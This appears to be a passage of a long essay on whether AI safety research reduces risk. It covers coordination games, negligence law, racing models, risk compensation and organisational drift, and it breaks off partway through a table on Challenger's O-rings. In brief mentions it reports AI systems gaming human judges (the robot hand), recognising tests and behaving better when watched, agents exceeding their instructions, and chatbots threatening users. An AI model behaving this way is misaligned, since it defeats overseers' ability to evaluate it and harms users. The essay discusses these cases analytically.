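Agreement is also harder with more companies, and a forum post on the same question predicted that many more well-funded teams would be close to building AGI in fifteen years' time. Another commenter argued that a joint project can start once enough people agree, whereas refraining from something valuable requires literally everyone to comply, though in fact only those who could build the system have to. If that group grows faster than the evidence improves, coordination could still become harder.

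### Two companies deciding whether to wait

A simple game with invented numbers shows what a shared belief about risk can and can't achieve. Two companies each decide whether to wait or to proceed with a dangerous system. Both believe that the chance of disaster is q if at least one of them proceeds. In a disaster, each company loses 10 units, no matter who caused it.

| What the company and its competitor do | Company's payoff | At q = 0.1 | At q = 0.4 |
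|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Company proceeds, competitor waits | 5 − 10q | 4 | 1 |
| Both proceed | 1 − 10q | 0 | −3 |
| Company waits, competitor proceeds | −10q | −1 | −4 |

At q = 0.1, a company does better by proceeding, whatever its competitor does. If the competitor waits, proceeding gives 4 instead of 3, and if the competitor proceeds, it gives 0 instead of −1. Both companies therefore proceed and get 0, although each would have got 3 if both had waited, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

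At q = 0.4, a company whose competitor waits gets 3 by waiting and 1 by proceeding, so waiting is best. If the competitor proceeds, waiting gives −4 and proceeding gives −3, so proceeding is best. This is an assurance game, in which each company wants to wait only if it expects the other to wait. Waiting becomes the better response to a competitor that waits once q rises above 0.2, where the payoff from proceeding, 5 − 10q, equals 3.

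How much trust does a company need in the assurance game? Let p be the probability it gives to the competitor waiting. Compared with proceeding, waiting gains it 10q − 2 if the competitor waits and loses it 1 if the competitor proceeds. Waiting is the better bet when

p × (10q − 2) > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (10q − 1)

At q = 0.3, the company will wait only if it thinks its competitor is more than 50% likely to wait. At q = 0.4, that threshold falls to a little over 33%. Stronger evidence of danger reduces the trust the companies need in each other, but they always need some. Even if both were certain of disaster, a company that expected its competitor to proceed would proceed too, because its own restraint wouldn't prevent anything. Lawfare's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* warns of a similar "contagion effect", in which one company's irresponsible practices weaken other companies' incentives.

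The companies also have to share the belief. If one thinks q is 0.4 and the other thinks it is 0.1, the second will proceed whatever the first does, and the first will proceed too if it knows this. A public demonstration that convinced both companies might change the outcome, but a private briefing for the more careful one would not.

Honest research could also make the companies less willing to wait. If both feared a 40% chance of disaster and researchers showed that the true figure was 10%, each would have an incentive to go ahead even if the other waited, although both would still be better off if both waited.

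The game includes only the two companies. If each lost only 2 units in a disaster because outsiders suffered most of the damage, proceeding would be the better choice at every q below 1. The companies could then agree completely about the danger and still go ahead. The evidence could affect their decision only if liability or regulation increased their losses from a disaster.

So shared understanding can change the companies' incentives without determining whether they cooperate. They still need a reason to trust each other, which verification tools might provide.

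### A test that an inspector can run

An inspector would struggle to enforce a rule that AI models must not help amateurs attack water utilities without a way to measure that help. Suppose researchers build simulated utilities, measure how far amateurs get in attacking them with a model's help, and show that different testers get similar scores and that the scores predict results in more realistic trials. A regulator could then set a score above which a developer must add safeguards, and the inspector could run the test and require them.

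Critch argued in 2020 that this kind of preparation was the main way technical research could reduce the risk of human extinction. He wanted researchers to anticipate, legitimise and fulfil "governance demands", meaning social and political pressure for a technology to have or avoid some effect on society. Lawmakers usually impose a requirement only if it looks achievable, so researchers who publish solutions early can make a future demand legitimate by showing that companies could meet it.

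Large companies can easily claim that a demand is impossible to meet when the necessary techniques are ten years of research away. Critch argues that this is harder, "though still possible", once the techniques exist. A company that meets the demand may have to contradict competitors who say nobody can. Critch also warns researchers against exaggerating how complete their solutions are, because that would undermine trust in later claims that a rule is feasible.

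This reasoning led Critch to an unusual view of which technical work matters. He scored research areas out of ten for how much they help prevent extinction, and called the scores entirely subjective. Interpretability and accountability each got 8, while robustness to unfamiliar conditions and learning people's preferences each got 1. He argued that companies already need robust products, so they will pay for that research themselves. Shah disagreed with this ranking of the problems and was much more optimistic that people would handle the governance problems without special effort. If Critch is right, training on human feedback does little to prepare for regulation, even though the large AI companies published more on it than on any other subject between 2022 and mid-2024.

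A safety test can fail to protect people for several reasons. It might measure something easy that has little to do with the danger, or developers might train their models to pass it. A model might also recognise the test and behave better than usual. Researchers can do something about these problems, but a regulator also needs the legal right to inspect the model and the power to delay its release, which only lawmakers can grant.

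Even a good test removes only one excuse for delaying regulation, that nobody knows how to write the rule. It could help more if regulators already had legal authority to adopt new tests as they appeared.

### Making safety cheap

Even a company that accepts the evidence may not act on it if doing so costs too much. Shlegeris thought cost would largely decide whether developers adopted an alignment method. If an aligned system cost only 10% more and a person could understand in a day why it was aligned, he thought it more likely than not that the people trying to build AGI would use the method. He based this on conversations with people at DeepMind and OpenAI, who told him they didn't want to kill everyone, and he believed them.

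A student objected that almost any software company would also promise good security and then fail to provide it. Shlegeris agreed, adding "that's how we might all die". He was optimistic about the case where safety is cheap, but worried much more about a world in which an unaligned system costs $10 billion, an aligned one costs $100 billion, and both prices halve every year. A company with $10 billion could build the unaligned system immediately but would have to wait more than three years to afford the aligned one.

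He thought it more likely that alignment would add time, perhaps three years, and doubted that the careful developers would have that large a lead. A safeguard that adds little to the budget may still be unattractive if it gives a competitor several months' advantage. To make careful behaviour more attractive, researchers would have to reduce the delay as well as the expense.

It can help to start some safety research before anybody knows exactly which systems will need it. Shlegeris compared AI to an operating system for a satellite that carries nuclear weapons. Engineers who think about security from the beginning can choose designs that make it drastically easier to prove the system secure. If they leave security until the end, they may have to redo much of the work.

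Companies may not pay for enough of this research themselves. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that safety research has large upfront costs and that competitors benefit from the results. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million to invent and would save the inventor and four competitors $60 million each. Together the five companies would gain $200 million after the cost of the invention, but the inventor would lose $40 million unless the others paid it for the idea. Trout works for an AI insurance company and favours insurance as part of the remedy, but the argument about shared benefits doesn't depend on that. It also supports having governments or charities fund research that anyone can use.

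A cheap safeguard changes the decision of an executive who cares a little about the danger. It has less effect on one who doesn't care at all or who thinks the safeguard makes the product worse, but its low price makes her refusal to use it harder to defend in court.

### Proving negligence

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and people injured by it can sue for damages. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains why they would find it hard to win against an AI company. They would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury, and under current law, not building or deploying the system doesn't count. If nobody has invented such a precaution, the case will probably fail however bad the injury is. Researchers who develop a working safeguard therefore give future victims a precaution they can argue the company should have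 taken.

An American case about tugboats shows how this can work. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, left Norfolk, Virginia, towing barges full of coal to New York. They passed a sheltered anchorage in fair weather, ran into a gale the next day, and each lost a barge. Four other tows had stopped at the anchorage, partly because their masters had heard a radio weather forecast. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* received no forecasts because their radios were broken.

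In *The Tj Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) rejected the tug owner's defence that only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios. He wrote that prudence usually matches common practice but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A suitable radio cost little and was reasonably reliable, and the master of the *Montrose* had testified that he would have taken shelter if he had received a forecast like the one broadcast that evening. The court held the tugs liable along with the barges, whose pumps had failed.

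Hand had a much stronger reason to overrule the industry's custom because engineers had made radios cheap and reliable, and forecasters had made predictions good enough that experienced sailors acted on them.

He stated his general test fifteen years later. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, dealt with a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have saved the barge, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, because the attendant had left 21 hours earlier. Hand wrote that an owner's liability for leaving out a precaution depends on whether

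B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, a company owes a precaution when the burden of taking it (B) is less than the expected harm it would prevent, which is the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L).

Hand applied his formula without numbers. He knew that workers were constantly moving barges around a crowded wartime harbour, so he could judge that an accident was reasonably likely. Nobody has comparable experience of disasters from new AI systems.

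Suppose a month of extra testing would cost $20 million and certainly prevent a disaster that would do $10 billion of damage. The developer is obliged to test if the probability of the disaster is above 0.2%. One expert puts it at 0.01%, which makes the expected loss $1 million, so the developer may skip the testing. Another puts it at 5%, for an expected loss of $500 million, 25 times the cost of testing. But if the testing would catch only one dangerous model in a hundred, its expected benefit would fall to $5 million even if the second expert is right. The court has to know how likely the disaster is and how well the precaution works, and experts can't estimate either with much confidence while the science is immature.

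*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using an AI system's own risk assessments to estimate the probability of harm and the size of the loss. Victims could obtain these assessments as evidence, which might show that a developer had been warned. But a court couldn't rely on the system's figures without knowing how accurate its predictions usually are, which researchers would first have to establish.

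Developers will have other defences. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts they will argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, even though they confidently predict the benefits of their systems. They might also say that a user who broke through the safeguards was the real cause. Published research could weaken both arguments by showing in advance that a particular attack works and that users will try it. The article also says that industry standards are emerging for red-teaming, risk analysis and outside audits. Following accepted standards would give a company some defence against a claim of recklessness, so weak standards could protect careless companies. But Hand's tugboat ruling allows an American court to find that the whole industry's standard is too low.

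A more serious weakness is that liability can discourage the research it needs. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the best legal basis for most claims against frontier developers. But he warns that fear of lawsuits will discourage developers from investigating poorly understood risks and disclosing what they find. If a company never runs a test, its opponents have no alarming result to use against it in court. Independent researchers don't have this reason to avoid alarming results, so their work may be especially valuable as evidence if they can get access to the systems.

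Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate the risks before anyone is hurt. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, favors liability more strongly and objects to treating it as a stopgap until regulation arrives. Liability directly addresses harm to outsiders, but a company can't pay more than it owns. If a disaster would bankrupt the company many times over, even an accurate Hand calculation would leave most of the damage out of the company's own costs.

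Courts could also make negligence claims workable without better research, by changing the rules so that victims need less technical knowledge. Ramakrishnan proposes that if an AI model does something closely analogous to a crime, the injured person should be able to reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. That would help people whose injuries the science can't yet explain.

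### Helping people who want to be careful

Some organisations would use AI safely if they knew how. A small water utility, for example, might buy an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to schedule repairs. The manager wants to be careful but employs nobody who understands AI. Researchers have found that such agents sometimes exceed their instructions when they can create further agents. The developer therefore sells the product with that ability switched off and a person's approval required before any valve moves, and explains why on one page. The manager keeps these settings, which makes the town safer without anyone there needing to read the research.

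The developer has to know which settings matter. If it warned customers about everything that might go wrong, most would ignore the warnings. Research can find the few failures that are likely and serious, and the developer can then prevent them by default.

The tugboat case also shows how safeguards can fail. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* did have radios, but they belonged to the masters, and the owner neither supplied nor supervised them. Hand called them "partly a toy". Similarly, the water utility's manager might approve every request without reading it, busy staff might turn off the approval step, or an update could make the old instructions wrong. Somebody at the utility has to be responsible for checking that the safeguards still work.

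A developer might also use instructions to shift blame to customers who know much less than it does, so designs that stay reasonably safe when nobody reads the instructions are better.

Good defaults do little to restrain the leaders of the company that sets them, but they can help outsiders distinguish ignorance from recklessness at the companies that buy the product. If the product ships with a safeguard on, somebody has to turn it off to use the product without it, and the system can record who did.

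### When leaders dispute the evidence

Leaders may reject the evidence however good it is, as the tobacco companies did. AI executives can dismiss it more easily while competent experts give very different estimates of the danger, because they can choose the estimate that suits them and may sincerely believe it.

The best reply is that the evidence only needs to persuade someone with power over the leader, such as a regulator, a judge, an insurer or the company's board. The owner of the *Hooper* didn't have to agree that tugs should carry radios. Trout describes insurers who audit their customers and enforce safety codes, though others have set prices too low to win business. An insurer can enforce safety codes on a customer who disagrees about the risk, as long as it can estimate the risk well enough to set a price or refuse cover.

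Clear evidence is also harder to deny. An executive can dismiss a vague warning as speculation, but if she rejects a test that independent laboratories have repeated, engineers and journalists can ask what is wrong with it and check her answer. Some of her staff may refuse to continue. She may still go ahead, particularly if she controls the board and expects no regulator to intervene.

This reply works less well when the people with power act late. Hand issued his ruling in July 1932, more than four years after the barges sank. That was soon enough for other tug owners to learn to carry radios, because the industry survived the loss of two barges. A correct ruling four years after a disaster that society could not recover from would be useless. To prevent such a disaster, researchers would have to convince someone before the release, and lawmakers would need to have already given that person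 the authority to stop it.

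## Can better safety techniques make reckless deployment more likely?

An effective safety technique can lead a company to release a system it would otherwise have withheld. The release is beneficial if the technique removes nearly all of the danger, but if it removes only part, the public may end up worse off than if the technique had never been invented.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe four ways alignment work could backfire. It might advance AI's capabilities more than its safeguards, give people a false sense of security, lead a company into the dangerous valley, or make a system more useful to someone who wants to do harm. They wrote for governments and charities that fund alignment research, and they want this funding to continue because they expect sensible precautions to make the work very beneficial overall.

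### Paying for safety and getting capability

Alignment work can help fund more capable AI. Guest and colleagues give GPT-4 as an example. Training on human feedback made it more helpful, so customers may have been willing to pay more for it, and OpenAI could spend the extra money on training the next model. Better models also help engineers build their successors.

Findings from safety research can also help make AI more capable. Hyena's designers wrote that they could not have developed the 2023 language model architecture, which handles longer texts, without inspiration from interpretability research. This supports Critch's point that interpretability helps developers build their next models faster. But Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental discoveries matter much, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

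The main proposed remedy is to fund work that reduces risk much more than it increases usefulness, such as research on detecting unusual behaviour. Companies already have good reasons to pay for usefulness. Applicants would have to explain why their project mainly reduces risk, and outside experts would look for flaws in the explanation. When a finding helps both safety and capability, researchers could share it only with people building safeguards, although other scientists would then find it harder to check.

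A funder who follows this advice must be able to distinguish safety from capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the standard safety tests separate the two. They took 26 chat models and a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, and calculated the single combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a capability score. They then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test, where 100% means the two rankings are identical.

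One of the tests was MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions that researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences. Its correlation with capability was 78.7%. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the figure was 62.1%. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so both "alignment" tests looked much like ordinary capability tests. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum summary of the study, reports high correlations with capability for around half of the safety tests. A company could therefore improve many of its safety scores by training a larger model and then advertise the improvement as safety research, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

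The study shows that more capable models score better on many safety tests, which is a problem for anybody who uses those tests to decide what to fund. It doesn't show that safety research makes models more capable. The models are old now (Llama-3 70B was among the best), and the figures may differ for their successors. Ren and colleagues found it hard to guess in advance which tests would be distinct from capability, so they asked anyone designing a new safety test to calculate and report its correlation with capability.

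*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom)*, a more recent forum essay, makes almost the opposite complaint. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The essay argues that careful companies lose revenue when they act on safety research, for example by refusing profitable contracts. Reckless companies may reject even convincing research because acting on it would cost them money. Safety research could then help the reckless companies get ahead.

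The same safety technique rarely both holds a company back and helps it build stronger models. Training on human feedback didn't hold back the companies that used it, because customers liked the results. A month of extra testing does hold a company back, but the company learns little from it about building a stronger model. So judging whether a safety research project will backfire requires looking at that particular project.

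### False security and bad masters

People can believe an alignment technique has succeeded when it hasn't. Guest and colleagues recall an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by having people judge its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which only looked like grasping. An executive who relies on similar judgements could release a dangerous system in good faith.

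A technique can also work today and fail on later systems. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, became notorious for threatening its users. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have used existing methods to make the chatbot behave better, but that Microsoft's failure to do so may have been good for the world. The episode alerted many people to alignment problems and did little harm, whereas a better-behaved chatbot might have convinced them that the problems were solved.

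This uncomfortable argument depends on the failure being small. It would be irresponsible to leave faults in a system that controls a power grid so that the public can learn from them. Researchers can get much of the same benefit by demonstrating failures in a laboratory and publishing the results.

To prevent a false sense of security, Guest and colleagues recommend that outside auditors assess the riskiest systems. Researchers should state whether they expect a method to keep working on more capable models. Developers should also be able to correct a bad release, for instance by letting people use a model online instead of downloading it.

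The remaining danger is that an aligned system also serves a malicious controller, whom Guest and colleagues call a "bad principal". A totalitarian government, for instance, could use a well-aligned system for mass surveillance, and would have less reason to hesitate if an accident was unlikely.

Guest and colleagues suggest denying bad principals licences and access to large computing clusters, and punishing misuse. They give higher priority to protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone who has them can largely remove the safety features with a few hundred dollars and an ordinary computer. These measures mostly keep powerful systems away from outsiders and do much less about someone who already runs a frontier developer, unless a regulator is willing to take away her licence.

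### Deriving the dangerous valley

The dangerous valley can arise even when a company means no harm and judges the risk correctly. In the earlier example, a release earns the company $10 billion (B) and brings everyone else another $10 billion (b). Let p be the probability of a disaster, H the total harm it would do, and s the share of H that falls on the company.

The company compares its own benefit with its own expected loss, and releases the system when

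B > s × p × H, or p < B / (s × H)

Society counts everyone's benefits and losses, so it gains only when

B + b > p × H, or p < (B + b) / H

If H is $1,000 billion and s is 0.05, a disaster costs the company $50 billion, and the valley again runs from 2% to 20%.

Now suppose that the system starts with a 30% chance of disaster. The company doesn't deploy it, so society neither gains nor loses. Researchers then cut the chance to 10%. The company's expected loss falls to $5 billion, so it deploys the system. Society gets benefits of $20 billion but an expected loss of $100 billion, so the research leaves it $80 billion worse off in expectation, even though the system is three times safer.

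| Chance of disaster | Society's net result when the company bears 5% of the harm | Society's net result when it bears 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 (no release) | 0 (no release) |
| 10% | −$80 billion (release) | 0 (no release) |
| 1% | +$10 billion (release) | +$10 billion (release) |

When the company bears half of the harm, it releases the system only if p is below 10/500, or 2%, which is also society's threshold. In general, the valley disappears when the company's share of the harm equals its share of the benefits, B / (B + b). If the company in this example bore all of the harm, it would refuse any release with a risk above 1%, including some that would do more good than harm.

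The table shows why liability and research complement each other. Liability keeps the 30% system off the market, but nobody benefits from an unreleased system. Research can make the system worth releasing, but a half-finished research programme leads to great damage if the company pays for only a twentieth of the harm. With both in place, partial progress does no harm, and complete progress produces a system worth releasing.

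Research backfires here only because it changes the company's decision. Suppose the chief executive is so reckless, or so sure of herself, that she would release the system even at a 30% risk. Society's expected loss is $280 billion, and research that cuts the risk to 10% reduces it to $80 billion. The valley is therefore a problem mainly with companies that calculate carefully and selfishly. If a company will release its system whatever the risk, every reduction in risk helps, which is a good argument for technical research when leaders are reckless.

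### Closing it in practice

Courts would struggle to close the valley through damages alone. The company is worth $50 billion, so it loses everything when s is 0.05 and could not pay for half of the harm, which would be $500 billion. Negligence is also hard to prove, which could reduce the expected payment further. Trout adds that companies may expect the government to rescue them, and that the founders of young technology companies tend to be overconfident. A founder who thinks a 10% risk is 1% will release the system even if she would have to pay for half of the harm.

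Guest and colleagues propose several other measures. Under a licensing system, an official whose interests are closer to the public's could block the release. Governments could limit access to the largest computing clusters, and developers could guard their models against theft, so that fewer people can make the decision. Companies could also reduce their gain from taking the risk by signing a "windfall clause", a promise to give away profits above some very high level. If the company in the example had to give away half of its $10 billion, it would release the system only if the risk were below 10%, instead of 20%, which narrows the valley a good deal but doesn't close it.

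The calculation assumes that the company knows the risk, makes a single decision and doesn't care about anyone else. It ignores accidents during training or testing, before any release. It also treats the 10% system and the 1% system as alternatives, when a research programme would normally reach the 10% system on the way to the 1% system. If the company would wait another year for the safer version, the valley does no harm. Whether it waits depends partly on its competitors, which the calculation leaves out.

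### A race with a prize for the winner

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how competition affects safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a maximum called μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster.

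A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a competitor succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

A team that doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own, can reason as follows. If it lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing to a successful competitor is worth the safety level times e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

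safety level = μ / (e × n)

or full safety when that figure reaches 1. More enmity and more teams make the race more dangerous. A larger μ makes it safer, because skill then decides the race and a team gains less by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where each team knows its own capability and where everyone knows everyone's. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

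| Teams, enmity and μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race in this model more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, the leading team lowers its safety just enough that the second team would gain nothing by overtaking it. At full enmity, a leader who is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Teams that don't know these capabilities can't react this way to a close competitor.

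The harmful knowledge in this model is about who is ahead, so the result doesn't show that understanding AI is dangerous. The teams already know exactly how likely each safety level is to cause a disaster, so the model doesn't cover the effect of a public demonstration of danger. It supports research that makes safety take less time, because this raises μ, which is higher when teams gain less by skimping. Doubling μ in the two-team race at full enmity cuts the risk in every column. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between teams, merging projects, and directing research towards approaches where taking risks brings little reward. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to profit-sharing, which could reduce enmity by giving the losers part of the prize.

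Information about competitors has a different effect in some newer models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance while facing the same hazard. Hiding capabilities makes it harder for the companies to hold back together, presumably because neither can see whether the other is holding back. In the 2013 model, the teams choose once and cannot make agreements, so they can use information about competitors only to compete. Companies that want to agree on a slower pace may need the same information that makes an uncontrolled race worse.

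Fudenberg and Koh also found that companies can keep racing permanently when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high. Safety research that lowers the risk could therefore restart a race that companies had stopped out of fear, so that each system would be safer but companies would build them faster. Similarly, in the two-company game, a company would no longer wait for its competitor once the danger fell to 10%.

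There is some experimental evidence as well as mathematical models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, where the unsafe choice brought faster progress and a growing private risk. Participants who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They weren't running AI companies, and they bore most of the risk themselves. But if executives react in the same way, a company that is behind its rivals will be more likely to skip a slow safeguard.

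### Spending safety on speed

AI governance researcher Robert Trager and several co-authors have studied how companies use safety improvements. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces their work with a thought experiment in which researchers find a cheap way to align many, but not all, AI systems and tell every relevant company and government about it. The question is whether the systems companies then build will necessarily be safer.

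Better safety techniques may not make deployment safer, because a company can use the improvement to take more risk elsewhere. Guest and colleagues call this risk compensation. In an invented example, a company can give its AI agent access to a few of its customers' files, with a 2% chance of a serious accident, or to all of them, with an 8% chance. It won't accept a risk above 5%, so it chooses limited access. A new technique then halves both risks. The company switches to full access because customers will pay more for it and the risk is now within its limit, so the risk it takes doubles from 2% to 4%.

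If the improvement had been smaller, the company would have kept to limited access and customers would have been safer. The result depends on what else the company could do with the added safety. A rule that capped risk at 2% would have prevented the increase, and the technique would still have saved the company money. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents the same model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe, concludes that safety research is plausibly extremely important but may not be enough alone. People also have to think about how companies will use it.

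Giving careful companies more resources may not make AI safer either. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Trager, Emery-Xu and a third co-author, studies the price of compute, the processing power that AI training requires. In its model (summarised in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*), each company divides its spending between safety, which lowers the chance of disaster, and performance, which helps it compete. The paper finds that subsidising the more safety-conscious companies doesn't reliably make AI safer when they are only slightly more careful than their competitors. A subsidised company can spend the money on performance too. A funder who wants more safety would probably do better to pay for safety work directly.

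### The dangers that leaders can see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), the cryptographer Wei Dai applies similar reasoning to the choice of research topics. He calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and officials understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow a release while it remains unsolved. An illegible problem is one they overlook or can't understand, so they may approve a release before it is solved.

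Dai concludes that solving a highly legible problem may do harm. Leaders would have delayed release until the problem was solved, so solving it brings the release forward and leaves less time for problems they haven't noticed. Making a hidden problem visible doesn't have this drawback, and he considers it almost as good as solving the problem. He says the idea came from wondering why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment.

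His examples of legible problems include chatbots that help terrorists or say they want to exterminate humanity. His follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists problems he considers harder to see. One is that AI systems might coordinate so well that wealth and power become concentrated in a few organisations. Another is that AI systems may be too poor at philosophy to help safely with alignment research.

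The numbers from the dangerous valley illustrate his argument. Suppose the 30% risk consists of 25 percentage points that the company can see and 5 that it can't. The company withholds the system because 25% exceeds its 20% threshold. Researchers then eliminate the visible risk. The company now believes the system is perfectly safe and releases it, but the real risk is 5%, which costs society an expected $30 billion.

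Many replies questioned whether leaders really wait for anything. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. Dai answered a similar objection by narrowing his claim to the problems that would actually hold up a release. The narrower argument is logically sound, but it applies to much less research if few problems hold up a release.

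Carlsmith's new job was to work on Anthropic's written specification of how its models should behave. A researcher who defended his choice thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay a model because of a mediocre specification, so without Carlsmith the same model would arrive at the same time with worse instructions. The researcher added that the best time to work on a danger may be just before it becomes serious, when it is visible enough to run experiments on. Problems are usually easier to solve once they are visible, and Dai sets that advantage aside by assuming that everything else is equal.

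John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, worried more about side effects than timing. He thinks people often solve visible problems in ways that make hidden ones worse, and his main example is training on human feedback. The robot hand suggests how this happens, because its training rewarded whatever looked right to the judges. It learned to look as if it was grasping, which made the fault harder to notice.

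One commenter traced the idea behind Dai's argument to a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who had asked what research he could do now to improve the plans of a company that is about to build a transformative system and is trying to be sensible. On this reading, both men want to work on problems that companies are neglecting, but they disagree about which problems the companies will notice in time. Dai expects leaders to keep missing the philosophical ones. More optimistic researchers expect the dangers of each new generation of models to become obvious to everyone, in which case it makes sense to have solutions ready.

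Work on a visible problem can also slow a release. Another commenter noted that if researchers who study attacks on AI safeguards keep breaking every defence, their results support more cautious policy. Dai's objection applies to solutions, but much safety research shows that a proposed solution doesn't work.

Dai's remedy has a limit that his critics barely discussed. Even if researchers show the company the hidden 5% risk, it will still release the system if it bears only a twentieth of the harm, because its threshold is then 20%. If it bore half of the harm, its threshold would be 2% and it would hold the system back, but only if someone had shown it the risk.

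## Do organisations act on dangers they understand?

Showing a company that its product is dangerous protects people only if the company then acts. Engineering in spaceflight and aviation was much more mature than it is in AI today, so we can use those fields to test the claim that people who understand a technology will use it correctly. Engineers raised concerns about both the Space Shuttle *Challenger* and the Boeing 737 MAX before anyone died. But airliners are among the safest ways to travel, so organisations do act on engineering knowledge under some conditions.

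### Calculating firms and drifting firms

One explanation of such disasters is that managers weigh the cost of following a safety rule against the cost of breaking it. Criminologists call a firm that behaves this way an "amoral calculator". Suppose skipping a test saves a company $30 million, the fine is $200 million, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected fine is $20 million, so the company skips the test.

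*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that a different explanation, the normalisation of deviance, fits AI companies better. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the *Challenger* disaster. She concluded that the managers who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. They were wrong because their organisation had gradually taught them to see a warning sign as normal.

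Barkett and colleagues list four mechanisms that produce this drift. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until the burden of proof shifts from those who want to proceed to those who want to wait. Structural secrecy is the loss of information through the ordinary division of labour, without anyone hiding it. For example, a manager summarises a test team's report, and the executive who decides never sees the alarming page. Independent oversight also erodes as regulators and companies work together for years and come to trust each other.

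The remaining mechanism is false assurance from past success. If each flight of a rocket has a 4% chance of disaster, the rocket will complete 24 flights safely about 38% of the time (0.96²⁴). A clean record is some evidence against very high risks, since a rocket with a 10% risk would survive 24 flights only 8% of the time. Barkett and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. But a clean record can hardly distinguish a 4% risk from a 0.1% risk, and it is little evidence about a flight in untried conditions.

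### Eight years of warnings about a rubber ring

The shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last launch. Its two solid rocket boosters were made of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, one of them a backup, sealed each joint between segments against hot gas. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the trouble to a 1977 test in which a joint bent open under pressure instead of closing. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this mattered. Engineers at Marshall disagreed, and in a January 1978 memo they warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". They called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable" in another memo a year later, to which the Commission found no reply. In December 1982, Marshall formally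 accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened, which meant a single failure could kill the crew. Three months later, NASA waived its requirement for a backup so that flights could continue.

Meanwhile, engineers kept finding damaged rings in boosters recovered from the sea.

| When | What engineers found | What the organisations did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 1.3 mm into a ring on the second flight | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
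| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints on the tenth flight | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 2.3 mm, and flew on because a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 2.4 mm missing |
| January 1985 | Hot gas got past the first ring in two joints between segments, on the coldest flight so far (12°C) | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| June 1985 | A ring near a booster's nozzle had lost 4.3 mm and had never sealed | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every flight |

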